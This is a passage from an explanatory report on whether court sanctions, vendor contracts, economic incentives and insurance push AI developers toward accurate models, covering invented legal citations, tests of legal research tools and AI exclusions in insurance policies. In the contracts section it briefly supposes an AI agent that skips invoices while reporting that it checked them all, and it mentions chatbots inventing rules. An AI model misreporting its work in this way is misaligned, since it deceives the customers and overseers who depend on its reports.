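The fault may have had little to do with the quality of any model. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) notes that a correct policy page existed but nothing made the chatbot's answers match it. Air Canada could presumably solve that by editing the reply or connecting the chatbot to the page, which would cost far less than getting a more accurate system from a supplier. Neither fix would change other airlines' chatbots.

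Another cheap option for companies that use generative AI is to label its answers as unreliable. A claimant has to prove reasonable reliance, and Sookman asks whether a customer who knows that AI systems make mistakes can reasonably rely on one. If courts decide the customer cannot, a reputation for errors would protect the deployer. Wong expects courts to resist the extreme version of this argument, since it would be odd for a general disclaimer to erase the duty of someone paid to give detailed legal or medical advice.

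The ruling gives even less reason to expect a change in models' dispositions. Rivers considered whether one answer was accurate and whether the airline had taken care. A company can satisfy both tests one topic at a time. An airline with a generative chatbot could correct its reply about bereavement fares and still have a model that makes up a rule when it cannot find one, as Cursor's chatbot did.

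## Invented court citations and the market for legal research tools

Legal work should put much stronger pressure on AI systems to be accurate than airline customer service does. The buyers are experts whose clients pay them to be right. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a citation leads to a real court decision. The opposing lawyer has a motive to check, and the judge can punish whoever got it wrong.

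### How courts punish invented citations

A language model can produce a plausible case name, volume and page number for a decision that no court made. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

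US federal judges punish invented citations mainly under Rule 11, which makes a lawyer who signs a filing vouch for its legal basis, and under their inherent power to punish bad faith. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. When the judge ordered the lawyer to explain himself, he submitted a filing with another false citation, and then filed a third. The judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. She wrote that she did not oppose lawyers using AI, but that citing cases he had not read was enough to break Rule 11.

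Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined the orders behind some of the other well-known entries in Charlotin's database. Penalties vary widely:

| Case | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 |
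| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | February and October 2026 | Default judgment against the client, and $38,877.59 in fees and costs |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court |

Vaquill counted 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, of which only 158 record a payment of more than $1 and 116 record a professional sanction. The median of those payments is $3,000, so the largest, in *Couvrette*, is far from typical. Judges also adjust the penalty based on how the lawyer behaves after the error. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Courts thus give lawyers a reason to check their work and admit mistakes, whichever AI system they used.

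### Whether the cases are rising or falling

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Yearly totals are still rising. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases of all kinds in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

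However, the database has grown at a steady rate during 2026. It held 712 cases in December 2025, when Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported five or six new ones a day. It held 1,455 on 17 May, an increase of roughly five a day, and grew at the same rate from then until October. The problem may be levelling off, though court decisions lag behind filings. The *Flycatcher* lawyer, for example, filed his first false citations in June 2025, and the judge punished him in February 2026.

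A count of filings with invented citations cannot show whether AI tools or their users are becoming more careful, because nobody knows how many filings AI helps to write. If lawyers filed four times as many AI-assisted briefs and each was half as likely to contain an invented citation, the count would double. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the known incidents are a tiny share of US litigation and that courts may miss others.

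People representing themselves account for 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries, and they are not the expert buyers on whom the argument for strong pressure depends. Some entries record only a warning. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Where a tool is named, about 57 entries mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Without knowing how much lawyers use each one, we can infer little from these counts about which is more accurate.

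### Why legal research tools retrieve and cite sources

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched AI research assistants in late 2023, a few months after the *Mata* ruling. These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. A chatbot without retrieval has to reconstruct the law from what it retained in training.

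Vendors advertised their legal research tools as a way to avoid invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, told lawyers that its assistant did not make up facts. The vendors evidently believed that lawyers would pay for accuracy, and they built and priced their products accordingly.

This is some evidence of selection for accuracy, but there are other explanations. Both companies already owned huge legal databases, and a chatbot that searches them is an obvious way to sell more subscriptions. Links also make an answer quicker to check, whether or not it is right. A lawyer who has to read every cited case anyway gains less from a lower error rate than one who can rely on the answer. Buyers may therefore be choosing these tools more because their answers are easy to check than because they are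 correct.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the vendors' claims. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put every question to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, and scored the answers by hand. Another scorer independently scored a sample of 48 and agreed with them 85 per cent of the time.

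An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to reply or gave no source for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

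All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate largely because it gave so few full answers. When it answered with sources, it was wrong nearly half the time. Westlaw's tool was wrong about as often when it answered, while Lexis+ AI was wrong about one time in five.

LexisNexis could defend its slogan only in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When asked about the opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and understand the source to notice them.

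Westlaw flags decisions that later courts have overruled, but in several answers its AI tool repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out the flagged ones. If so, the filter removed a citation that might have alerted a lawyer to the problem, but left the overruled rule in the answer.

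The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The vendors made testing difficult. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out, and LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360, that law firms should use their purchasing power to demand public tests. Otherwise, he warned, the companies with the most grandiose claims could capture the market.

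The vendors changed their advertising. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compared old and current versions of the vendors' web pages. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of one post, and several companies now tell customers to "trust but verify". Harvey, a newer legal AI company, published its own hallucination rate. The new slogans are more honest, but they leave the checking to the customer.

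### Tests since 2024

The same LLRX article calls the Stanford results outdated and says legal tools have improved greatly since. This is plausible, but published tests of the current Lexis and Westlaw products are hard to find. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, from August 2026, still quotes the Stanford figure of about one error in six. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that independent tests of legal AI are slow to appear and measure different things. In one, law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to other professors' answers, but that is weak evidence of how often the AI was wrong.

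The evidence on general models is better. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 got 6.57 per cent of its citations wrong, a statistically significant worsening. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about an even chance of containing at least one error.

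*NitiBench+* (2026) found much better results on Thai law. It tested 33 models, and in one part they had to cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models invented almost no citations, while some smaller open models invented around a fifth of theirs. One developer's further training on legal material reduced its model's rate of invented citations only from 14.9 to 11.1 per cent. Statutes are probably easier to memorise than millions of court decisions, so these findings don't contradict the ChatGPT results.

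Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch the errors by inserting mistakes into real appeal briefs from before ChatGPT. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case and 97 per cent of citations that attached the wrong name to a real case. It caught 84 per cent of misrepresented cases, but only 18 per cent of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A court would also need to know how often such a checker flags correct citations. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind the post, about a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, far more than in ordinary filings.

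Automatic checks that are easy to run could therefore make invented cases rare while catching fewer of the misdescribed ones. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors from Charlotin's database, in which 53 per cent were invented citations and 26 per cent misrepresented real cases. If courts and vendors screen mainly for invented cases, developers will have less reason to fix misrepresentations of real ones.

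### Pieces Technologies and an error rate no hospital could check

Hospitals faced a similar problem with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals, at least four of which were supplying patient data to Pieces.

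A hospital could hardly have tested the claim itself. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, its staff would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would have taken 25,000 hours. The hospital would also have needed to know which errors Pieces counted as severe, just as law firms needed to know what LexisNexis meant by "hallucination-free".

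Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor check the figure. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The settlement addressed the company's advertising and did not require more accurate software. It could help hospitals choose between products, but only if competitors publish comparable figures, which a settlement with one company cannot require.

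### Who pays when a legal AI tool is wrong

In all the cases above, the court punished the lawyer or the client, not the AI company. One lawyer defended himself by quoting LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations and was fined $3,500, according to LLRX. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer who filed false quotations and had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court spared the firm because it had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

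In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) argue that users who lose money have little chance of recovering it from the provider. Many providers disclaim liability in their terms, and small ones could not afford to pay for a widespread error. Customers also cannot see error rates before they buy, so a provider gains little by lowering its own. Amir, Chriki and Omer propose insurance with premiums tied to performance, which would give providers a direct financial reason to improve.

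The remaining pressure on vendors comes through sales. LexisNexis' *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* promotes the company's own products by listing lawyers' penalties and warning against general-purpose chatbots. Fear of punishment therefore probably steers some lawyers towards specialised tools, but the fines are small. Legal Reader puts all recorded monetary sanctions at a little over $1.15 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what Thomson Reuters paid for Casetext.

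The best general chatbots now invent far fewer citations than those of 2023, but there is little sign that court penalties caused this. Most cases in Charlotin's database come from the United States, yet proprietary models did well on Thai statutes, which suggests that they improved because of general training and not because American lawyers were fined.

Market pressure for reliable tools is weakest among the people most often caught citing invented cases. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford says it is no wonder that people who cannot afford a lawyer depend on free or low-cost AI tools. They seldom know enough law to spot a fake case, and they may lack access to the databases where they could check. Liu and colleagues ask developers to build citation checks into free models, have the models decline legal work they cannot do well, or switch to a stronger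 model for serious legal questions. Each of these would require more computing power or reduce usage, and the users who benefit pay little or nothing.

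## What AI vendors' contracts promise when a model is wrong

Lawyers paid their own fines for invented citations, and Air Canada paid for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. The contract with the developer mainly determines whether a company in that position can recover its loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both use standard contracts for business customers, with separate terms for consumers. Both promise to pay if someone claims that their AI infringed that person's intellectual property, but neither promises correct answers.

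The companies revise these contracts often. OpenAI's services agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's user forum. OpenAI replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. In the 2026 text, OpenAI still refuses liability for customers' content. The cap on damages is also unchanged, according to an automated summary on ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular products, date from 13 November 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas.

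### Who has to check the answers

Anthropic gives no warranty that a model's output is "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer has to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy, but guarantees that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. That guarantee should help a customer when a documented feature stops working, but probably not when a chatbot invents a refund rule.

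Anthropic also requires its customers to warn their users to check factual claims independently, because the claims may be false or out of date. *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's contract database, lists three software agreements that repeat this warning almost word for word. A software company can therefore pass the duty of checking to its clients, which may also make it harder for them to sue over a wrong answer.

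OpenAI uses similar wording for products it sells to professionals. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and must not rely "primarily or solely" on it in decisions about patients. OpenAI warns users of its financial tools that data and output "may be inaccurate, delayed, or outdated". A hospital or investment firm that buys these products still has to pay someone to check their output.

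OpenAI's service terms also make customers responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Customers must set suitable limits and review the agents' actions, which is hard if an agent misreports its work. If an agent skips 12 of 400 invoices but reports checking them all, these terms leave any loss with the customer.

### Intellectual property claims

Both developers treat intellectual property claims very differently from errors in a model's output. If a third party claims that the output infringes its copyright, for example, the developer will defend the customer and pay the resulting judgment, and the usual cap on damages does not apply. Anthropic has offered this indemnity since 1 January 2024, according to *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, a post on the law firm Proskauer's technology blog.

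Under the 2025 agreement, if OpenAI thought an infringement claim was likely, it would buy the necessary rights, or replace or change the service. If neither was practical, it could end the contract and refund any prepaid fees. Optimists hope errors will work in roughly the same way, with the cost reaching the developer and giving it a reason to change the product.

OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer ignored or switched off OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features, or should have known that the output infringed. It also excludes output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products. Most deployers put a model's answers into their own software, so a strict reading of that exception could remove much of the protection. Anthropic's similar exception applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

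Developers have sensible reasons not to offer the same protection for errors as for infringement. A developer chooses the training data, so it can reduce the risk of infringement for all its customers at once. The harm from a wrong answer depends much more on how the customer uses it. A wrong date may be harmless in a draft email but lose a case in a court filing. Customers with full protection might also stop checking the model's answers.

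Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers must also cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about their applications or content. If a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot sued OpenAI instead of the airline, the airline would probably have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The agreement does not cap this obligation. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they supplied or about prohibited uses of the service.

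| | Anthropic (June 2025) | OpenAI (May 2025, with service terms of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | No warranty | No warranty, but the service must match its documentation |
| Intellectual property claims against the customer | Anthropic pays, with no ceiling | OpenAI pays, with no ceiling |
| Claims that the customer must cover | Claims about its data or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its content or prohibited uses |
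| Ceiling on most other damages | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Notice of changes | New terms and prices | Updates that materially reduce functionality |

### What a liability cap is worth

Both companies also exclude lost profits in most cases, and Anthropic's cap extends to claims for negligence and strict product liability. The caps apply only as far as the law allows, so a court or arbitrator could set one aside.

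The contract-review tool costs $20,000 a year and has a 4 per cent yearly chance of a $500,000 mistake. If its seller used the same cap, a customer could recover at most $20,000, or 4 per cent of the loss, and only after proving that the seller owed it damages despite the disclaimer of accuracy. The seller's expected cost would be at most $800 a year (4 per cent of $20,000), while the customer's expected loss would be $20,000 a year before any recovery.

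Cutting the risk from 4 to 1 per cent would save the customer $15,000 a year in expected losses, but the seller at most $600 in damages. The seller's incentive to improve the tool would therefore have to come almost entirely from customers who pay more for a better one or leave for a rival.

Such caps seem to be common. The website State of AI reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability, a March 2025 finding it attributes to the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. Only 33 per cent offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 per cent of contracts guarantee that the product will match its documentation. By these figures, OpenAI offers more than most vendors. The same website gives Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, which does not match Anthropic's own terms, so its other figures may be wrong too.

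### Guarantees, audits and the freedom to leave

Customers can try to negotiate better terms. Anthropic accepts changes to its terms if both parties sign them, so large customers may have stronger protection in private contracts. A buyer worried about errors could ask for compensation when the model is wrong, a guaranteed error rate, the right to audit the model, and notice before the developer changes it, little of which the standard terms provide.

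OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request an independent auditor's report once a year, but the report covers security and does not measure how often the model is wrong. OpenAI also promises to tell customers about any update that materially reduces the service's functionality, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Smaller changes in behaviour, such as the slight loss of quality when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's replies, may not count as a material reduction.

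A guaranteed error rate would shift some of the cost of errors to the vendor, but it is hard to write and enforce. Suppose a vendor guarantees that no more than 1 per cent of answers will be wrong, and the customer finds 14 errors in 1,000 answers. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1 per cent would make at least 14 errors about 13 per cent of the time, so the vendor could plausibly blame chance. Twenty errors would be much stronger evidence, since the same system would make at least 20 in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The two sides would also have to agree on which questions count and who decides whether an answer is wrong.

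Without such guarantees, a dissatisfied customer's main option is to leave. Anthropic's customers can end the standard contract at any time. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that committed to a minimum payment and left early would usually still owe the rest, unless it left because OpenAI had broken the contract. Since OpenAI does not promise accuracy, wrong answers alone would probably not count as a breach. An airline that signed a large commitment in January and found a more reliable model in March might have to pay for both, which would slow the spread of the better model.

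The contracts also limit what developers learn from mistakes. Anthropic may not train models on business customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI may not use them to improve its services without the customer's explicit agreement. These rules protect confidential information, but they also mean that a chatbot's bad answer inside one company does not automatically help the developer improve its next model. Both developers may use feedback that customers choose to send, so a deployer that reports an error helps fix a model its competitors also use. It can keep the benefit to itself by adding an instruction to its own chatbot instead.

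### How a loss could reach the developer through the price

Even if a developer never pays damages, customers may pay more for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this process. In its example, competing travel agencies use one developer's language model in their customer service chatbots. When a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer does not bear this loss directly, which is roughly its position under the standard contracts.

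The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training for its model.
2. Each agency separately bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much extra safety training to pay for, which improves only its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps. The developer knows that an agency will agree to a higher fee if it expects fewer accidents, so the developer can profit from safety without paying for accidents.

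Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit sold as *c = a + b/(n_eff)^β*, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* sets how much imperfect training adds to it. The effective number of safety-training examples is *n_eff*, and *β* determines how quickly errors fall as examples accumulate. The formula follows scaling laws, which describe how language models' errors shrink as training data grows.

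Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.5. With 100 effective examples, errors add 0.2/√100 = 0.02 to the cost of each unit. With 400, they add 0.2/√400 = 0.01, so four times as much data halves the cost of errors. Halving it again would take 1,600 examples. Tsoy sets the highest price any customer would pay at 1, so going from 100 to 400 examples saves 1 per cent of that price on every sale.

Tsoy gives the developer's examples less weight than the agency's own because they are less relevant to travel bookings. If the developer's training includes *n* examples, they count as *n^ρ* of the agency's, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as 100 of the agency's, and an agency could reach the equivalent of 400 by adding 300 of its own. But the developer's examples help every agency that uses the model.

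An agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, so it has a target total and pays only for the examples the developer has not supplied. If the target is 400 and the developer's contribution rises from 100 to 250, the agency cuts its own from 300 to 150, and its chatbot is no safer. The developer's extra work saves the agency money, but it makes the chatbot safer only once the developer alone supplies more than 400 examples.

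### Why deployers may spend more than the industry would choose

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the agencies and the developer. An agency with lower costs wins some sales from its rivals, and it counts those sales as a gain even though part of that gain is its rivals' loss.

Tsoy rates the similarity of the agencies' products from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean closer substitutes. With five agencies, a similarity of 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas give each agency a target about 2.4 times the level that maximises industry profit. The target is also above the level that maximises Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which is customers' benefits plus industry profits. At a similarity of 0.5, the agencies would still spend more than the level that maximises industry profit, but slightly less than the level that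 maximises welfare.

More competitors do not necessarily make chatbots safer, however. If similarity and market size stay the same, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about a quarter, because each sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer.

These results do not show that competition makes chatbots too safe for the public, because Tsoy's main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to customers that the agencies do not pay for, such as a missed refund that nobody claims. Adding this harm usually strengthens the case for safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If training can't, Tsoy finds that the best level of spending may fall, because cheaper and safer products sell more and every sale carries some remaining risk.

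### Why developers may spend too little

The developer pays the full cost of its safety training but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $30,000 of extra training would be worth $10,000 a year to each of five agencies. The agencies would gain $50,000 in the first year, so the training would be worthwhile for the industry. But if the developer can capture only half of each agency's gain through higher fees, it collects $25,000 that year and may decide against the training.

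The agencies would be better off if they all contributed another $1,000 or more. In Tsoy's model they don't, because each agency bargains separately and only after the training. Tsoy suggests a subsidy for the developer's safety work, which a regulator could partly fund by taxing the companies that benefit.

The type of fee also affects how much the developer can collect. A per-token fee raises an agency's cost for every sale and makes it less competitive, while a flat subscription does not, so agencies resist high per-token fees. With five agencies and a similarity of 0.8, the developer would collect about $3,500 of each agency's $10,000 gain through a per-token fee, compared with $5,000 through a subscription. AI companies often charge businesses by the token, which may weaken their reason to invest in safety.

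In the model, the developer always spends less than would maximise industry profit while the agencies still pay for training of their own. If the developer does so much training that the agencies stop their own, strong competition between the agencies can push the developer's spending above that level.

### Would liability for the developer help?

Tsoy finds that making a developer pay for some accidents does little to make its models safer if the law only moves existing costs from one company to another. Suppose accidents cost an agency $100,000 a year, and a new law makes the developer responsible for $40,000 of that. The developer raises its fee by $40,000, and both companies' profits and safety spending stay the same.

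Tsoy reaches this result by assuming that the developer and each agency can negotiate the agency's own safety training along with the fee. A developer might not need to raise its fee. OpenAI's 2025 terms already required customers to cover claims about their applications, although a new law could forbid such a clause.

Making companies pay for harm that previously cost them nothing is different from dividing an existing cost between them. If better training would prevent most of the accidents, the extra liability increases spending on safety. If training would prevent few of them, the liability mostly makes the product more expensive, which reduces sales and leaves less to gain from safety. In Moffatt's case, either the airline or the customer had to pay. Holding the airline responsible added a cost that it would otherwise have avoided, while splitting the same C$812 between the airline and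 a supplier might have changed very little.

### How far the model applies

Tsoy considers only routine errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The formula would not describe a fault that appears only in unusual conditions missing from the training examples. Tsoy also assumes that all the agencies are alike and that AI gives none of them enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business.

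The main model has a single developer, which sounds unrealistic. Tsoy argues that competition between developers would lower the fees without changing safety spending, as long as switching cost customers enough for developers to still make a profit. Agencies that build on an AI model with public parameters would usually end up with less total safety training, because they would not benefit from a developer's continuing work.

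The results also depend on how the model is built. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one developer and one deployer, a weak safety rule could reduce safety. Tsoy uses a different cost formula, adds competing deployers, and finds no such effect.

Two other assumptions matter more for buyers of AI. The first is that the agencies know how much safety training the developer has done when they negotiate the fee, whereas real customers often cannot tell which system is more reliable before they buy. The second is that buyers negotiate the fee, which many customers do not do. Anthropic charges its published prices unless the parties agree otherwise, so a small business can only accept the price or go elsewhere.

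The model also depends on accidents costing the agencies money. If only 2 per cent of harmed customers recover their losses, and compensation is an agency's only cost from accidents, then *b* is one-fiftieth of what it would be with full compensation. With *β* at 0.5, the agency's target for safety training falls to about 7 per cent of its level under full compensation, and accidents become almost four times as common. The developer then has much less to gain from selling a safer model.

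## Insurers: excluding AI, or testing it and covering it

The standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic leave deployers with most of the cost of a wrong answer, but a deployer may be able to pass that cost to an insurer. If insurers charged more to cover error-prone AI, its deployers would pay the higher premium every year, even if nobody ever sued. So far insurers can do this mainly under affirmative cover, which names AI losses and agrees to pay for them. Silent cover, which neither names nor excludes AI losses, is much more common. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording for excluding AI losses from a policy.

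### The three standard exclusions

Many US companies buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when their business harms someone else. In the standard policy, Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Most US commercial insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk.

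In January 2026 ISO published three optional amendments for generative AI, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it removes, if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
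| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers goods already sold and work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

A hardware shop's chatbot might tell one customer to mix two cleaning products, injuring him, and tell another that a rival shop sells stolen goods. If the shop's policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer pays for neither claim. If it includes CG 40 48, the insurer pays for the injury but not the defamation. CG 35 08 would matter more to a manufacturer whose AI-written assembly instructions led to an accident.

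All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The definition does not depend on quality, so the forms apply equally to a chatbot that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a million.

These forms would probably have made no difference to Air Canada, because Jake Moffatt lost money, which is not bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury. Companies insure against that kind of mistake with errors and omissions policies, and some insurers have written their own AI exclusions for those. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", and Carrier Management reports that it extends to a company's failure to notice AI-generated content from someone else.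 Under wording that broad, an accountant might lose cover because a client's spreadsheet contained an AI-generated figure.

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that broad wording can also hurt the insurer. A definition of AI that includes predictive text and long-standing medical software can be challenged as ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

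### How many insurers use them

An insurer may file an AI exclusion without planning to use it. In November 2025 the insurance group AIG told the Financial Times that it had filed generative AI exclusions but "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. In October 2026 Verisk's forms were still only an option for AIG and its competitor Chubb, as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do. A list of insurers that have filed the forms would therefore overstate how many intend to use them.

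Predictions of rapid adoption come partly from people with an interest in it. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells insurance for AI losses, expected 95 per cent of insurers to use the exclusions immediately. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, also expected rapid adoption but noted that strict exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

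By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. The law firm Fenwick has observed that insurers can also narrow cover through new definitions and application questions, so even a full count of exclusions would miss part of the change.

In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed AI exclusions. On an earnings call that Saini (2026) describes in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Studer argued that when AI only adds to an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part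 in a loss from the other causes. This is a serious practical objection, although Marsh is not neutral, because it negotiates cover for companies that buy insurance.

Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". But in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Both may be right, since many losses never become claims.

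### Why silent cover rewards nobody

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, meaning that policies neither expressly include nor exclude it. According to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), an employment practices policy may pay if a hiring tool discriminates against applicants, and a cyber or property policy may pay if a logistics platform fails.

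Silent cover protects the deployer but does little to encourage better AI, because an insurer that has not asked about a company's chatbot cannot charge less for a good one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced. It cites a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, but they suggest insurers know little about the AI they cover.

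Professional liability insurers may be moving faster. Insurance Business also reports research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either explicitly covering it or excluding it absolutely. This need not contradict Aon's estimate, which is for all kinds of insurance.

### Who sells affirmative cover, and what they check

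Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base such policies on simulations that test how likely the AI is to make mistakes. A company whose AI fails these tests may have to pay more or go without cover.

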